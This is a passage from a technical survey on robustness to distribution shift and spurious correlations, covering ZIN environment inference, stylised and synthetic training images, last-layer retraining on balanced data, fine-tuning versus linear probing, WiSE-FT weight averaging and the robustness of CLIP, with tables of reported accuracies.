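The method that Lin and colleagues propose, also called ZIN, needs extra information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. A small network $\rho$ uses $Z$ to assign examples to $K$ domains, and training solves

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_k(w \circ \phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \phi)\Big].$$

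Here $R_k$ is the loss on the examples assigned to domain $k$, and $w_k$ is a classifier trained for that domain alone. The bracket measures how much better a separate classifier does than the shared one. The network $\rho$ is trained to assign examples to domains so that this difference is as large as possible, while the featuriser $\phi$ is trained to produce features that keep it small.

Under further assumptions about the features, Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions are both sufficient and necessary for the method to select exactly the invariant features:

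- No division based on $Z$ may change the relation between the invariant features and the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ must change its relation to the label.

The first condition excludes using the label itself as $Z$. If all the examples labelled 1 were in one domain and all those labelled 0 in the other, no feature would have the same relation to the label in both, so the penalty would penalise the invariant features too. EIIL can assign each example freely, so it does not exclude this division. Creager and colleagues analyse a simplified version of EIIL's objective for which dividing by label is one of several equally good solutions.

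Lin and colleagues tested the method on identifying land cover types from satellite data. They trained on locations outside Africa and used Africa as the unseen domain.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| ERM with climate data as an extra input | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| EIIL | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| ZIN with climate data | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| ZIN with location | 72.2% | 66.1% |

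With location as $Z$, ID accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with ERM and OOD accuracy was 7.8 points higher, one of the clearer trade-offs between the two on natural data. The ERM figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of both changes. Giving ERM the climate data as an input raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, but using the same data to divide the examples raised OOD accuracy. Climate worked less well than location, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate being informative about land cover, in violation of their first condition.

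Location records where each example came from, so this experiment replaces the boundaries between domains but still uses data from varied sources. The choice of $Z$ also matters. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict smiling on CelebA data in which smiling correlated with gender, and withheld gender from the model. The table gives accuracy on the training data and the average and lowest accuracy on the test data.

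| Method | Training | Test average | Test worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN with one other attribute | 90.6% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four | 83.6% | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven | 83.1% | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM with gender as the domain | 81.3% | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using a single attribute had no effect, but using seven, including age, glasses and a big nose, gave most of the improvement that came from knowing the gender. Some of these attributes probably differ in frequency between men and women, so together they carry information about gender. A data collector would have to hope that the available records are similarly related to the unknown spurious feature.

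Repeated measurements from one source are another kind of side information. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, simulated systems such as populations of predators and prey, whose growth rates and other parameters differed between domains. Their method starts with several randomly initialised predictors, assigns each recorded trajectory to the one that predicts it best, retrains the predictors on their assigned trajectories and repeats. They report that the inferred domains quickly converged to the true ones. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because all the points on a trajectory are known to come from the same domain, whereas a collection of unrelated photographs has no such grouping. The method also learns how each domain behaves instead of discarding what differs between domains.

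### Synthetic domains

A designer who already knows which feature is spurious does not need several domains to identify it, and can vary that feature artificially. Recolouring the Colored MNIST digits at random would make colour useless for prediction, and ERM would then learn the digit without any constraint. But on the version of the dataset where colour is invariant, the same recolouring would remove the right feature, and a model that then relied on the digit would be correct only about 10% of the time in the test domain.

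Experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show how much such changes can help on natural images. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to create a stylised version without the original textures. The results below, for a ResNet-50, come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The renditions are artworks such as paintings and sculptures, and the corrupted images are photographs with artificial damage.

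| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylised | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on the originals | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

Training on stylised images alone lowered ID accuracy by 15.7 points and raised accuracy on renditions by only 3.1. Training on both the stylised images and the original photographs gave larger gains and lowered ID accuracy by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on the photographs afterwards raised ID accuracy above its original level and kept part of the OOD gain.

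That last network still relied on texture. On images where shape and texture indicated different classes, it followed shape 20.5% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the network trained only on the originals. Its higher accuracy therefore did not come from classifying images independently of texture. The additional training and variety may have improved its features in other ways.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used photographs in which the objects had been cut out and placed on random backgrounds. They kept the features of an ImageNet network fixed and trained a new final layer on a mixture of these images and ordinary ones. This helped mainly with changes of background, the kind of shift the synthetic images were designed to address. Accuracy improved on new images with random backgrounds and on objects placed in front of paintings, but fell slightly on ordinary photographs, where the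 background is informative. It improved only slightly on renditions, because backgrounds are not the main difference between a photograph and an artwork.

Such editing must also change the spurious feature without damaging the rest of the image. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, covering the technicians' metal markers would not have been enough, because most other regions of the image also identified the hospital. Generative models can make more elaborate changes, and Goel and colleagues used one in 2020 to create extra examples of rare groups. However, their method needs group labels for the training data, so it does not solve the problem of an unknown spurious feature.

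### Retraining only the last layer

A small balanced dataset can replace many of these assumptions. Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network on all the ordinary data with ERM. They then discard its last layer, keep the features fixed and train a new last layer on data where every group is equally common. The spurious feature no longer predicts the label in these data, so the new layer should give it little weight.

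On Waterbirds, they trained the new layer on about 500 balanced images, compared with 4,795 for the original network. The balanced images came from the validation set, which other methods use only for tuning. To balance the groups, they needed to know the background as well as the bird in each image. The table's average accuracies weight the groups by their shares in the training data, so they measure ID accuracy.

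| Dataset | ERM: average / worst | New last layer: average / worst | Average lost | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 4.0 | 41.4 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 4.9 | 14.5 |

Worst-group accuracy is higher than with Just Train Twice on all four datasets, although both methods use the same kind of group-labelled validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should train on them as well as use them to choose settings.

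Whether the lost average accuracy matters depends on the mix of cases the model will be used on. If all four Waterbirds groups were equally common, the ERM model trained by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues would have an average accuracy of 85.4%, calculated from their published group accuracies. The model with the new last layer has at least 92.9% accuracy in every group, so its average would be at least 7.5 points higher.

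An ideal model would lose no accuracy on Waterbirds, because the bird alone determines the label, but a real network misidentifies some birds, and the background then helps in the usual mix of images. The choice of data for the new layer also affects how much accuracy is lost. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced subset of the original training images instead of new ones, average accuracy was 97.0% and worst-group accuracy 90.2%, so the average fell by only 1.1 points. On CelebA, reusing training images gave lower worst-group accuracy (80.7%) and slightly lower average accuracy (90.6%) than using new images.

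The method works because ERM often learns the invariant feature even when its predictions rely on the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds themselves. In another Waterbirds network, the final score for a class was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so changing the weights in the last layer could largely separate the two.

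Retraining the last layer on balanced data does not always work. In one artificial dataset, the top half of each image showed a simple digit and the bottom half a car or a truck. A new last layer could distinguish cars from trucks well when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the original training images, but not when it always matched. A few exceptions in the original training data may therefore matter even if the last layer is later retrained on balanced data.

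Pretraining also matters, and all the main image results used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Without that pretraining, a new last layer gave only 53.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Training only a new last layer on Waterbirds, on top of ImageNet features, gave 88.7%. Most of the useful features on this dataset therefore came from ImageNet, and the balanced images mainly determined how to weight them. On CelebA, which has far more training images, the method reached 85.0% without pretraining.

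These results are for known groups, all of which appear in the balanced data, which is why Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish their task from domain generalisation. A new last layer can correct for a spurious feature that someone has identified and annotated, but the balanced data give no information about a feature that nobody has noticed.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Pretraining on broad data can supply features that a network would not learn from a single training domain, but fine-tuning can damage them. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning, which updates every layer of a pretrained network, with linear probing, which keeps the features fixed and trains only the last layer. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning had 85% in-distribution (ID) and 59% out-of-distribution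 (OOD) accuracy, and linear probing had 83% and 66%. Keeping the features fixed thus lowered ID accuracy by 2 points and raised OOD accuracy by 7, without domain labels.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features only in the directions in which the training data vary. A small example based on their linear model shows the effect. The correct rule is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the model predicts

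$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2).$$

Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, but $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data for the task. Linear probing changes only $v$ and finds $v = 2$, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. If it starts at $v = 0$ and takes very small steps, it stops at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$, whose product is 2. Since $b_2$ is still 1, the resulting rule is

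$$\hat{y} = 2x_1 + 1.25x_2.$$

It makes no errors on the training data, but underestimates the effect of $x_2$ in any domain where $x_2$ varies.

Kumar and colleagues propose linear probing first, to find a suitable last layer, and then fine-tuning from there. In the example, the training error is already zero after linear probing, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In their experiments, the combination raised ID accuracy by about 1 point and OOD accuracy by about 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so the trade-off between the two was avoidable on average. Stopping fine-tuning early did not achieve the same result.

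Fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy than linear probing when the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was small. The theory assumes good features and a large shift. Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretraining can provide good features if its data cover the inputs of both the training and test domains.

Averaging two sets of weights is another way to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) mainly uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot classification.

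A large CLIP model used in this way had 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted versions of it. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the average under shift to 71.8%. Wortsman and colleagues also found that more aggressive fine-tuning could raise accuracy on the target data while greatly reducing it under shift, and that target accuracy did not predict which settings would be most robust.

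Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model in the usual way and then combines the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$, which came close to the best result in many experiments, so a user can choose it without data from the test domain. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging probably works here because both sets of weights share a starting point, and accuracy remains high along the line between them.

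On the five shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, it improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, including 3.5 on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, while accuracy on the original distribution fell by at most 0.3 points. The gains on FMoW and iWildCam, both WILDS datasets, are larger than those of CORAL, IRM or Group DRO over ERM in Koh and colleagues' comparison. But the starting models were very different, so this does not show that WiSE-FT would beat those methods if they were also applied to CLIP.

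### Whether pretraining supplies the missing domains

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests several possible causes of CLIP's robustness and concludes that the choice of training distribution is the dominant one. It rules out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function as explanations for the large gains in robustness. Changing the training images from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web, affected robustness substantially. This is consistent with the idea that varied data make a model robust, but it does not identify which kind of variety matters.

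A model trained on much of the web may also have seen images very similar to those in the test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests this by removing the pretraining images that resemble the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do. Models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models with comparable performance. Near copies of the test images therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage.

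However, removing close matches does not necessarily remove a whole domain. The remaining images may still include drawings, paintings and unusual viewpoints from which a model can learn how an object's appearance varies. The result is compatible with broad pretraining working because its data contain many distributions, even if none closely matches the test set.

Galstyan and colleagues' results with a tumour detector that used features learned from everyday photographs suggest that pretraining may help even when its data contain nothing like the test domain. General visual features may depend less on particular hospitals' staining methods than features learned from a few hospitals' images.

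But learning good features in pretraining does not determine which features the final model will use. The ERM model on Waterbirds started from ImageNet pretraining and still had only 74.9% accuracy in its worst group, because backgrounds helped predict the labels in its training data. The balanced images corrected this by adding information that was missing from both ImageNet and the ordinary Waterbirds data.

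The CLIP experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and do not measure what newer models can do. In more recent speech experiments by Derrida and colleagues, a large pretrained model did much worse on an unfamiliar codec than a model trained on speech from that codec, which suggests that gaps remain. Broad pretraining seems to help mainly by supplying variation in advance, without domain labels, so that users have to collect fewer distributions. But it is harder to judge whether that variation covers a particular new domain, especially if the pretraining data are not public.
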